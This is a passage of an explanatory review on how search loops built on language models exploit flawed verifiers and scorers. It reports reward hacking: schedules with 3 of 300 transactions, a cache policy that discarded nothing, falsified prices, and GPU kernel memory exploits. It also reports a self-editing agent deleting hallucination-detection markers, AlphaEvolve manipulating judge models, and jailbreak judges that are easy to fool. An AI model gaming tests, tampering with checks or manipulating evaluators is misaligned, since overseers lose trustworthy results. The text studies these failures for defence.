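Adding ε/2 to every radius in a valid packing raises the sum of the radii for each pair by ε, which is exactly what the verifier allows, and no circle crosses a wall by more than ε/2. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the total over 26 circles grows by 26 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Moving the centres slightly outward uses the remaining slack at the walls. This is equivalent to packing the original circles into a square of side 1 + ε, which adds another 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The slack can therefore add at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the total.

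Published records differ by amounts not much larger than this, and their verifiers differ too. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which introduces a search system that also trains the model's weights, notes that OpenEvolve's verifier allows a slack of 10⁻⁶ while AlphaEvolve's allows none. ThetaEvolve uses OpenEvolve's version. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that needs far fewer samples. Its main run also allowed a slack of 10⁻⁶, and a second run used AlphaEvolve's strict check.

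Subtracting ε from every radius turns any packing that passed a check with tolerance ε into a valid one, and lowers the sum of the radii by 26 × 10⁻⁶. The table includes this correction. AlphaEvolve's sum is the full-precision value given in *CodeEvolve*.

| Packing of 26 circles | Published sum | Slack | Sum after correction | Lead over AlphaEvolve after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.6358628 | 0 | 2.6358628 | – |
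| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 2.6359833 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359573 | 0.000095 |
| ShinkaEvolve, strict run | 2.6359777 | 0 | 2.6359777 | 0.000115 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.6359857 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359597 | 0.000097 |

ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve both beat AlphaEvolve's packing at zero tolerance. ShinkaEvolve's published lead of 0.00012 is more than seven times what the tolerance could add, and its strict run confirms the result. But ThetaEvolve's lead of 0.0000024 over ShinkaEvolve's main run is well within what the tolerance could add, so it doesn't show which packing is better. *ThetaEvolve* also gives ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, although ShinkaEvolve's code allows 10⁻⁶. OpenEvolve's developers claim only to match published results, and a packing that matches under their verifier could fall short by up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ under a strict one.

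These are also comparisons with an old AlphaEvolve packing. Georgiev and colleagues say they cut their first published version to a few digits because the existing record tables gave only three decimal places. After others refined it, a short new run of AlphaEvolve beat the refinements. They think further progress on this problem depends mostly on computing time.

The correction barely lowers the sum of the radii when the slack is small. If rounding is the only source of error, shrinking each radius by 10⁻¹⁵ is enough and lowers the sum by 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The designer can also avoid the problem by not letting the candidate choose the radii. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) uses a simplified version with equal circles as a teaching example. The candidate supplies only the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius that fits, which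 is the smaller of the shortest distance to a wall and half the shortest distance between two centres. For circles of different sizes, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the best radii for given centres, although its solvers usually have tolerances of their own.

Ordinary mistakes in a verifier can also make results hard to compare. *ThetaEvolve* reports typing errors in the evaluation function that AlphaEvolve's developers published for one autocorrelation problem. Its results for that problem use a corrected verifier, so they can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's.

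### Positivity on a grid

A function can satisfy a condition at every point that a verifier tests and break it almost everywhere else. Suppose a problem requires a function to be positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The function

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(πNx)

equals 0.1 at every one of these points, because the sine is zero there. Halfway between two of them the sine is 1 or −1, and f is −0.9. The function is negative on about 80% of the interval, yet the verifier accepts it.

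A limit on how fast the function can change closes the gap. Let L be a number such that the function never changes by more than L times the distance between two points (a *Lipschitz constant*), and let h be the spacing of the grid. Every point is within h/2 of a grid point, so the function can't fall below

grid minimum − Lh/2

anywhere in the interval. For the example, L is πN and h is 1/N, so the bound is 0.1 − π/2 = −1.47, and the verifier rejects the function.

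This method needs a finer grid. The function g(x) = 1.1 − sin²(πNx), for example, is always positive, with a minimum of 0.1. To certify it, the verifier needs Lh/2 to be below 0.1, which takes about 16 grid points per wave instead of one. A function of three variables that oscillates like this in each of them would need about 16³, or 4,096, times as many points, and one of ten variables about a trillion times as many. The method also can't certify a function that touches zero without crossing it, because any margin pushes the bound below zero, and the best solutions to such problems often touch the limit.

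The value of L must come from a proof or from a restriction on the allowed functions. A verifier that estimated L from the slopes at the grid points would get zero for f, because f is flat at each of them. Testing random points instead of a fixed grid would expose f almost immediately, but it could miss a function with one very narrow dip.

### Interval arithmetic

*Interval arithmetic* tests whole stretches of the line without a separate Lipschitz constant. A program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and calculates with both, rounding outward so that the true result lies between the limits. It can evaluate f for all x between 0.4/N and 0.6/N at once. The squared sine there is between 0.90 and 1, so f is between −0.9 and −0.8, which proves that f is negative on the whole stretch. If the limits for f on a stretch have opposite signs, the verifier splits the stretch and tests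 each part.

*A Counterexample to the Exact Eight-Point Angular-Energy Conjecture* (2026) uses a strict verifier. It represents each real number by an interval with fractions as endpoints, and if an interval contains zero, the program stops without assigning a sign. To locate a critical height, the verifier proves that an expression is positive at 0.97769858 and negative at 0.97769859, so the height must lie between those values.

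Interval bounds tend to widen during a calculation. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. Splitting the range of x into many small pieces tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

A proof by intervals also has to cover the whole range. *Prime Labelings of Trees* (2026) describes checkers that accept a set of intervals only if it leaves no gaps. They replace logarithms and exponentials with fractions known to be too high or too low, whichever is safe for the comparison. The search programs that proposed the intervals are not part of the proof. *A proof of Schmeisser's conjecture* (2026), which claims to settle a conjecture about the zeros of polynomials, similarly uses rounded arithmetic only to propose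 a whole number, then decides whether it is right by exact comparisons of whole numbers. AlphaEvolve had searched for counterexamples and found none, which is weak evidence for the conjecture. Both papers say that no proof assistant has verified their checking programs or the complete argument, so a reader still has to trust the code.

### The moving sofa

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The sofa must fit inside the corridor throughout the movement, but a program describes the movement as a list of positions. A verifier that checked only those positions would accept a sofa of any length, because the path could have one position before the corner and the next one after it.

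In the experiments of Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator started with a sofa that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor along the way. Tao explains that, to prevent clipping, the team counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside at all times. This is *conservative scoring*, which settles every uncertainty against the candidate. In three dimensions, where the corridor turns twice, standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors built up over thousands of intersections. The team instead represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path into very small steps, and verified which points stayed inside throughout.

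AlphaEvolve found good sofas even with conservative scoring. It came within 0.02% of the optimal area of 2.2195 for the original problem, and within 1.5% of the best known shape for a sofa that has to turn both left and right. Its three-dimensional sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, about 1.6% below the team's best estimate of 1.84. That rigorous lower bound is still higher than the team's estimates for two earlier candidates, 1.7391 and 1.7699. Because those figures are only estimates, the team says only that it believes the new sofa is larger.

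Because a rigorous score is cautious, it can understate a construction's value by more than the improvement a search is looking for. If the older sofas had measured 1.82, the rigorous score of 1.81 could not have shown an improvement, even though the estimate was 1.84. More computing reduces the understatement by allowing smaller steps and a finer cloud of points.

Conservative scoring also makes it safe to give the search more freedom. When a problem involves an integral, the program approximates it by a sum, and someone must choose how finely to divide the range. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose worked well, provided the score accounted for the worst possible approximation error, so that a coarse division lowered the score.

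### A ranking function that could count steps

A verifier can also leak information about its own progress. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. Shapes defined by polynomial equations can have *singular points*, where they cross themselves or come to a sharp tip. Mathematicians smooth such a point with a *blow-up*, which replaces it with all the directions through it, and they may have to repeat this many times. To prove that the process ends, they use a *ranking function*, a value calculated from the current shape that keeps falling and can't fall forever. Nobody knows a general ranking function for shapes of four or more dimensions over number systems in which adding 1 to itself a fixed number of times gives zero.

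The evaluator simulated blow-ups on a list of test singularities and penalized a candidate function whenever its value failed to fall as required. Early runs found functions that used time-dependent signals left in the simulator's state. Bérczi gives the example of the number of exceptional divisors (the new pieces that blow-ups create), which grows at every step. In a simulation of fewer than 1,000 steps, 1,000 minus this number would stay positive and fall at every step. This function would score perfectly without containing any information about the singularity, and it would not prove that the process ever ends.

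Bérczi then restricted the function's inputs to a fixed list of numbers calculated from the current shape, with no access to the history of the run. A further test required identical inputs to give identical outputs. That test catches hidden memory and randomness, but it would not have caught the clock if the count were among the inputs, so the restriction matters more. The restriction may also exclude legitimate functions, since classical ranking functions for ordinary numbers use the exceptional divisors created so far, although a more recent one does not use that history.

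The revised search produced a function with no violations on 71 test singularities. Bérczi then found counterexamples to a conjecture based on it, extended the list to 100 difficult cases that included them, and ran the search again. The new function had no violations on any of the 100. It supports a conjecture, but like the tiling program scored only on perfect squares, it could fail on cases outside the list. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments, each lasting from three hours to two days, and spent more time on the scoring and test cases than on anything else.

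Bérczi's second report addresses a related shortcut, in which a program relies on arbitrary labels. The vertices of a network, for example, can be numbered in any order without changing the network. The evaluator randomly shuffles each test case's labels several times and uses the lowest score, so a program that depends on one numbering fails.

### Proof in Lean

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. A Lean proof can cover infinitely many cases and allows no numerical tolerance. But it proves only the statement someone wrote in Lean, so if that statement omits a condition, a construction could again pass the check without meeting the intended requirements.

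Running Lean on every candidate would slow a search down, but some conditions allow a cheaper exact test. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) evolves controllers, which are rules for steering a system such as a docking vehicle, and requires evidence that each one is safe. On its linear problems, this comes down to showing that a quadratic expression is never negative. The verifier rewrites the expression as a sum of squares using exact fractions. For example,

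2x² + 2xy + 3y² = 2(x + y/2)² + (5/2)y²

has two positive coefficients on the right, so it can't be negative for any x and y. If the middle term were 6xy, the last coefficient would be −3/2 and the verifier would reject the candidate. The test takes milliseconds, and Lean can later check the same identity without searching for a proof.

For a harder problem involving three-dimensional rotations, the loop uses rounded arithmetic and applies the exact test only to the winners. The method also rejects safe controllers that have no certificate of the chosen kind. A quadratic expression that is never negative can always be written as a sum of squares, but some higher-degree polynomials that are never negative cannot.

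Georgiev and colleagues obtained a Lean proof for one of AlphaEvolve's general constructions. A *Kakeya set* is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set small. The team worked in finite spaces with p points along each axis, where p is prime, and scored each program on many large primes. Since this list was finite, they asked another Google system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of each promising set, and compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. In three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, turned one of the resulting arguments into a complete Lean proof. It could do so because the argument was elementary and Lean's library already contained everything the proof needed.

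In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, and AlphaProof could not handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The team checked that proof and the five-dimensional one by hand.

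## How do evolved programs exploit the scorers of software and systems tasks?

Evaluators score schedulers and GPU code by running them and measuring their speed or cost, whereas a verifier can inspect a mathematical construction directly. These measurements are valid only if the program did all the work. Many systems scorers don't check this, since an engineer who writes a scheduler by hand has no reason to drop most of the jobs. A search loop, however, keeps whatever scores highest, including programs that drop jobs.

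### Why speed and cost reward unfinished work

Leaving jobs out of a schedule usually improves its score, because every job takes time and money. Suppose a scorer gives a program 300 jobs and divides 300 by the time the returned schedule takes. A schedule of all 300 jobs that takes 100 seconds scores 3 jobs per second. A schedule of ten jobs that takes 4 seconds scores 75, because the scorer doesn't count the jobs in the schedule.

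Multiplying the score by the share of jobs done would rule out this example, but a program could still raise its score by skipping jobs. If 5% of the jobs cause most of the delays, a program that skips them might finish 20% sooner. Its score would then be 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 times what it would get by completing every job. A scorer of this kind has to reject incomplete work or set a penalty that always outweighs the gain from skipping jobs.

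*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025), a Berkeley study of program search on ten systems problems, argues that systems work suits the method because correctness is easy to check. For example, a simple test can show whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. Such tests are easy, but someone has to think of writing them, and in several of the study's own experiments the search found a missing check before the researchers did.

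### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

In the largest audit of this problem, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) replayed 600 logged runs, 40 for each pairing of five tasks with three search methods. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its strategy during the search. In each run, GPT-5 mini wrote 200 candidate programs.

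The control was *independent sampling*, in which the model wrote 8,000 programs from the task description without seeing earlier attempts or scores. If a search method can't beat this control, its feedback and selection add nothing.

One task was to order 300 database transactions. Transactions that touch the same data can't run at the same time, so a good order shortens the total time and raises throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling. That program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted the schedule.

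Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted the transactions they scheduled. When they allowed only complete schedules on both sides of the comparison, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the winning program in each of its 40 runs had scheduled every transaction.

The exploit was rare, with an incomplete program coming out best in only 3 of the 120 runs on this task. But a user normally keeps the best result of several runs, so an exploit in any one of them is likely to be the result they keep. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one does is 22% over ten runs and 64% over 40. EvoX's 40 clean runs are therefore weak evidence that it resists the exploit, since a system with the same 2.5% rate would have 40 clean runs 36% of the time.

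The table shows what each scorer accepted and how often such a program was the best of its run. PRISM is a scheduler for serving language models, and Cloudcast plans data transfers between cloud regions. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
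| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A broadcast that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks showed no exploits because their evaluators check the output itself. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any result with a point outside the permitted triangle. PRISM had the most exploits, but they were the easiest to remove because its logs already recorded how many requests each program served. The researchers could filter out the exploits without running anything. Without that filter, the highest-scoring program of all three methods would have been one that ignored most requests.

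### Why running the program again missed the Cloudcast exploit

A Cloudcast program receives a map of cloud regions, with a price for each link between them, and returns a plan for copying a dataset to several destinations as cheaply as possible. The simulator then calculates the bill using the link prices in the submitted plan, not those in the original map.

Because the simulator uses the prices listed in the plan, a program can lower its bill by listing false ones. For example, if a link costs 9 cents per gigabyte but the plan lists it at 1 cent, the simulator charges $1 to send 100 gigabytes instead of $9. The plan still passes a completeness test because all the data arrives. Rerunning the program confirms only that the score is repeatable, since the program returns the same false price and the simulator calculates the same wrong bill.

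Oved and colleagues caught these plans only by comparing their links with the original network. The plans had little effect on the results. Removing one that had been the best EvoX program on Cloudcast lowered EvoX's ratio to independent sampling from 1.08 to 1.05. When the researchers repeated the systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the winners of three runs again misstated their prices, but no winner used the transaction exploit.

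### What was left of the lead at equal cost

The audit also tested whether the usual comparison with independent sampling is fair. Researchers normally give both methods the same number of candidates, but a candidate from a search loop uses more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, because the earlier programs in its prompt take up more space as the search proceeds. One evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and one independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000, so sampling can make about six attempts with the tokens that the search uses for one.

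Oved and colleagues compared evolved and sampled programs at equal token budgets. The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, with the range across the three search methods. All figures are after the audit.

| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
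| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method and was slightly behind on one. On the other three, all Heilbronn, it led by 23 to 28%. The researchers think this is because editing a good Heilbronn program keeps producing better ones, while on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

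The paper concludes that evolution's lead is often an accounting artifact, but its table suggests a different emphasis. Switching from equal candidates to equal tokens lowered the average ratio across the 15 pairs only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 pairs were already within 5% at equal candidates. The one very large lead disappeared because someone counted the transactions. It was still 5.06 at equal tokens, since the search had found the exploit early and with few tokens.

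Oved and colleagues state most of the limits of their comparison. The comparison covers only five tasks. The pool of samples ran out at 28 to 48 million tokens, only about a fifth of the logged evolution, when the evolved scores were still rising. Sampling had nearly levelled off, with the last doubling of the pool adding between nothing and 3.6%. The reported margins are therefore lower bounds on what a longer search would show. However, the method favoured evolution by letting it divide each budget among whichever number of runs gave the best result.

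The choice of model mattered more than any of this. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the pattern held on the two mathematical tasks, with a lead of 1 to 7% on circle packing and 17 to 26% on Heilbronn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, the average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30. On Cloudcast, where GPT-5 mini had shown almost no benefit, the ratio was 1.53 to 1.59. The value of evolution on a task depends on the model that writes the programs. All three models are small ones from 2025, and the audit can't show how the comparison would turn out with the strongest current models.

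### A load balancer that ignored 97% of the experts

Some scores leave out the amount of work altogether. Cheng and colleagues had a search loop balance the load in a *mixture-of-experts* model, a language model made of many subnetworks ("experts"), of which only a few process each token. The experts are spread over many GPUs, and some are much busier than others. The program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. Half of its score was the speed of the program, and the other half was a balance factor:

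balance = average load per GPU / highest load on any GPU

If three GPUs carry loads of 90, 60 and 30, the balance is the mean load divided by the maximum, or 60/90 = 0.67. If a program drops most of the work and leaves each GPU with a load of 10, the balance is a perfect 1, the same as if the GPUs shared all of the work equally.

One evolved program reached a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which would leave a real model without nearly all its parts. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The search also produced a legitimate improvement. Its best algorithm matched the balance of an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory and ran 13 times faster, in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

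Other searches in the study got around constraints instead of skipping work. On Prism, a task of placing models on GPUs, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The memory check then raised an error, which the program caught before continuing as if there were no limit. On Cloudcast, a candidate cut its costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. Both happened when the language model could rewrite the whole file, so Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting it to small edits. The audit at IBM, which used tasks from the same group's benchmark, still found Cloudcast programs that sent nothing.

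### A cache policy that discarded nothing

One missing piece of code led to an exploit in a search for better memory management. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache*, which can take up more memory than the model itself when the prompt is long. An *eviction policy* discards the less important entries. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies and scored them on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining information in long texts.

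Two of the evolved policies scored 95.6 when instructed to discard 88% of the cache, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache. The result looked too good, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

The original code sorted the tokens so that the most important ones came last, then returned only the end of the list. An edit by the language model removed the instruction that cut the list, so the function returned every token. The evaluator measured the quality of the model's answers but not how much of the cache was kept, so keeping everything was the best possible policy. With the instruction restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both well below the 84.6 of the best policy from the whole project.

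The same edit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1073, the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache, within about half a point of the project's best. At iteration 1264, another program scored higher, at 95.6. It also lacked the instruction that cut the list, but this time the deletion was in a function outside the section that the file's comments marked as editable. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention those markers, and the software didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues discarded this program and reported the one from iteration 1073. Two companion runs stalled before they saved any results, so it is unclear how often a long search would end this way.

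Poudel and colleagues suggest using a stronger model with better reasoning, which they expect to respect such boundaries more often. They didn't test this, since their runs used a 35-billion-parameter model with its reasoning switched off. By contrast, Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not solved the long-standing problem of systems gaming their objectives and can make it worse. The Berkeley experiments give some support to this argument, since their main runs used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and the study still reports several exploits.

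### Two cases from Sakana AI

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes *GPU kernels*, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software for this work. In a statement that Hackster quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company later said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized, strengthened the test harness and promised a revised paper.

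Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that most researchers use for such kernels, describes a common memory exploit. An empty kernel passes, and is extremely fast, if the evaluator reads its output from reused memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. In another pattern on the lab's list, a program contains a real kernel but never calls it, using an existing library function instead.

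The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such flaws can inflate an average. The researchers ran Sakana AI's new search system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known flaws. On some flawed tasks, kernels reached fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. These figures describe the new system, so they don't show how much of the original claim was real.

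The tasks had flaws as well as the harness. In some, the correct outputs were tiny. If every correct value is about 0.000001 and the checker tolerates errors up to 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. In others, the outputs barely changed between random inputs, so a kernel could return fixed values and pass. Each task also had only one input size, and a kernel written for that size could fail on any other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already identified about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark. Lange and colleagues built a replacement that tests each kernel on varied inputs. The best speedup they report on it for a network's forward pass is 2.5 times.

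Sakana AI's second case is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes how the agent scores each new version of itself on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In the main experiment, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The paper reports no harmful behaviour in that experiment. The improvement carried over to another benchmark, Polyglot, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

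The exploit occurred in a separate, preliminary experiment on *hallucinated* tool use, in which a model reports that it ran a tool, such as a set of software tests, when it did not. The experiment aimed to evolve an agent that did this less. The checker relied on special markers in the record of tool use. One version of the agent, number 114 in the archive, removed the markers despite instructions not to. The checker could then no longer detect false reports, so they stopped affecting the agent's score. Another version improved its score without changing the markers. Exploits were more frequent when the checking functions were visible to the agent.

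Like the Cloudcast simulator, this checker relied on information that the candidate controlled. The Cloudcast program supplied the prices used to calculate its own bill, and the self-editing agent could alter the evidence of what it had done.

### How selection spreads an exploit

An exploit can start as an accident. Language models sometimes remove an instruction from a function by mistake. If one candidate in 500 contained such an edit, a run of 1,500 candidates would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. In ordinary programming, someone would notice the bug and fix it, but a search loop without the right check can give the faulty program a record score.

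The loop then builds on the record, and the programs descended from it inherit the flaw unless an edit repairs it. Suppose a population of 40 programs contains one exploit, and an exploit leaves twice as many surviving copies per round as a legitimate program. The ratio of exploits to legitimate programs starts at 1 to 39 and doubles every round. After six rounds it is 64 to 39, so 62% of the programs are exploits, and after ten rounds 96% are.

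The IBM audit found this pattern in real logs. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Deleting the winner from such a run would only make another copy the winner. Oved and colleagues went through each run from the beginning and kept track of the best program that passed the check. They needed to rerun a program only when its score beat the best valid score so far, about six times per run instead of 200. Even so, they dropped three runs whose top-scoring programs were all copies of the exploit.

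Legitimate programs rarely regain the lead once an exploit takes it. On transaction scheduling, the exploit scored about 21,300, while the best complete schedule from any run scored about 4,400. A 10% improvement on that schedule would be a major advance on this task, but the selection rule would still rank it far below the exploit, with less than a quarter of the exploit's score.

An exploit also stops selection from improving the parts of a program that no longer affect the score. The two cache policies that kept every token both scored 95.6, although one was 41 points better than the other after the repair. Each program's token ranking no longer affected its score, so a bad ranking could survive selection as easily as a good one.

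How far an exploit spreads depends partly on how the loop chooses parents. A loop that always builds on the current best program would use the exploit in every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to any agent in its archive with some probability, so lineages without the exploit can still continue. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations, called *islands*, and only occasionally exchanges programs between them. In the 1,500-iteration cache search, the exploit still became the overall winner despite 12 islands, because the loop ranked every program by the same faulty score.

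## What happens when the scorer is a language model, as in jailbreak testing?

A few lines of code can count the transactions in a schedule, but they can't determine whether an answer gives someone dangerous help. For this, researchers use a judge, either a general language model or a trained classifier. Judges repeatedly give the wrong verdict on some kinds of text. A search loop that optimizes a judge's verdict therefore keeps both the candidates that deserve a high score and those that get one by mistake.

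### Two games with cheap models in the scoring

Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen when they let AlphaEvolve write programs that call language models. In the first such experiment, they asked for a program that could identify hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units of play money for each function it identified correctly. It paid 1 unit to learn a function's value at one point and 10 units to question an *oracle*, a language model that knew the function and had instructions to answer only simple questions about it. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

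To avoid overfitting, the team tested every program on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of model calls per program, so the oracle had to be a very cheap model. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic, and passed the answers to a second model that wrote code to find the exact formula. Then AlphaEvolve found phrasings that sometimes got the oracle to reveal the function. After that, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they got the formula from the oracle. Testing on a hundred functions did not prevent this, because the trick did not depend on the function.

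The team then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". A one-word answer can't contain a formula, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, especially when the function was complicated. A yes-or-no answer that is always right carries at most one bit of information, while one that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so a program would need about twice as many questions. The evolved programs still beat programs that made no model calls, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

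The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards played by cheap language models. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth about only one of the doors. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

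Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that earns $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It scored only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards could not reliably answer its convoluted questions, so the evaluator's error lowered the score of a correct solution.

AlphaEvolve first reworded the questions to make them clearer, which raised the score to $94. It then wrote messages that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, and the score rose to a perfect $110. A program that solved the puzzle with reliable guards would get the same score, so no one could detect the exploit from the score alone.

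### How judge errors change an attack success rate

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse. To test how easily this happens, researchers run search loops in which one program proposes inputs, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer. A study can produce thousands of answers, so people rarely read them all.

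Suppose a method makes one attempt per request, and a share t of the answers is really harmful. The judge misses a share β of the harmful answers (its false negative rate) and wrongly flags a share α of the others (its false positive rate). It therefore flags (1 − β)t of all answers correctly and α(1 − t) of them wrongly, which gives

observed rate = (1 − β)t + α(1 − t)

If the true success rate t is 10%, the judge's false positive rate α is 10% and its false negative rate β is 15%, the observed success rate is 8.5% + 9% = 17.5%, and less than half of the observed successes are real. A method that never worked would still score 10%. False positives matter more when the target model is harder to break. With the same judge and a true rate of 1%, the observed rate is 10.75%, and 92% of the flagged answers are false positives.

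The formula also shows how much a search gains from eliciting harmful answers and from exploiting the judge's errors. Starting from the first example, raising the true rate by one point raises the observed rate by 1 − α − β, or 0.75 points. Raising the false positive rate by one point raises it by 1 − t, or 0.9 points. A search therefore raises the observed rate slightly more by increasing the false positive rate than by increasing the true rate by the same amount.

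Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

t = (observed rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the example, this gives (17.5 − 10)/0.75 = 10%. The error rates α and β have to be estimated from answers like those the attack produced, because they can change from one attack or target model to another.

### Any success in many tries

Many evaluations count a request as a success if the judge flags any of N answers. There is a good reason for this, since a real user can also try again. But false positives accumulate along with real successes. If none of the answers is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

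1 − (1 − α)^N

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as jailbreaks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after 100. Keeping that chance below 5% over 100 tries would require a false positive rate of about one in 2,000.

A judge's errors tend to cluster on particular topics and styles. Suppose they all fall on a tenth of the requests, where the judge wrongly marks 10% of the answers as successes. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries per request it reports a false success on about 10% of requests, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. A search may raise this back toward 63% if it learns to produce the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong.

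Missed successes matter less when an attack is tried repeatedly. A judge that misses 15% of harmful answers will miss both of two independent ones only about 2% of the time. With more tries, an inflated success rate becomes more likely and an understated one less likely.

### Human labels for 6,642 flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges perform under attack, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT judge, a trained classifier, screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. Answers labelled 3 or more on a five-point scale counted as harmful. The labels measured whether the model complied with the request, so instructions that would not work in practice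 could still count as harmful.

People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful. That is 22%, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of these answers. (The study prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its counts settle the matter.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was barely better, and the researchers report it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. When the researchers sent the harmful requests unmodified, HarmBench's own classifier correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

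Changing the score threshold would not have fixed this. When JailJudge scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers, a random harmful answer got a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Chance is 50%. The lowest figure came from an attack that uses a judge's verdict to guide its search. Combining judges did not help much either, because they made the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

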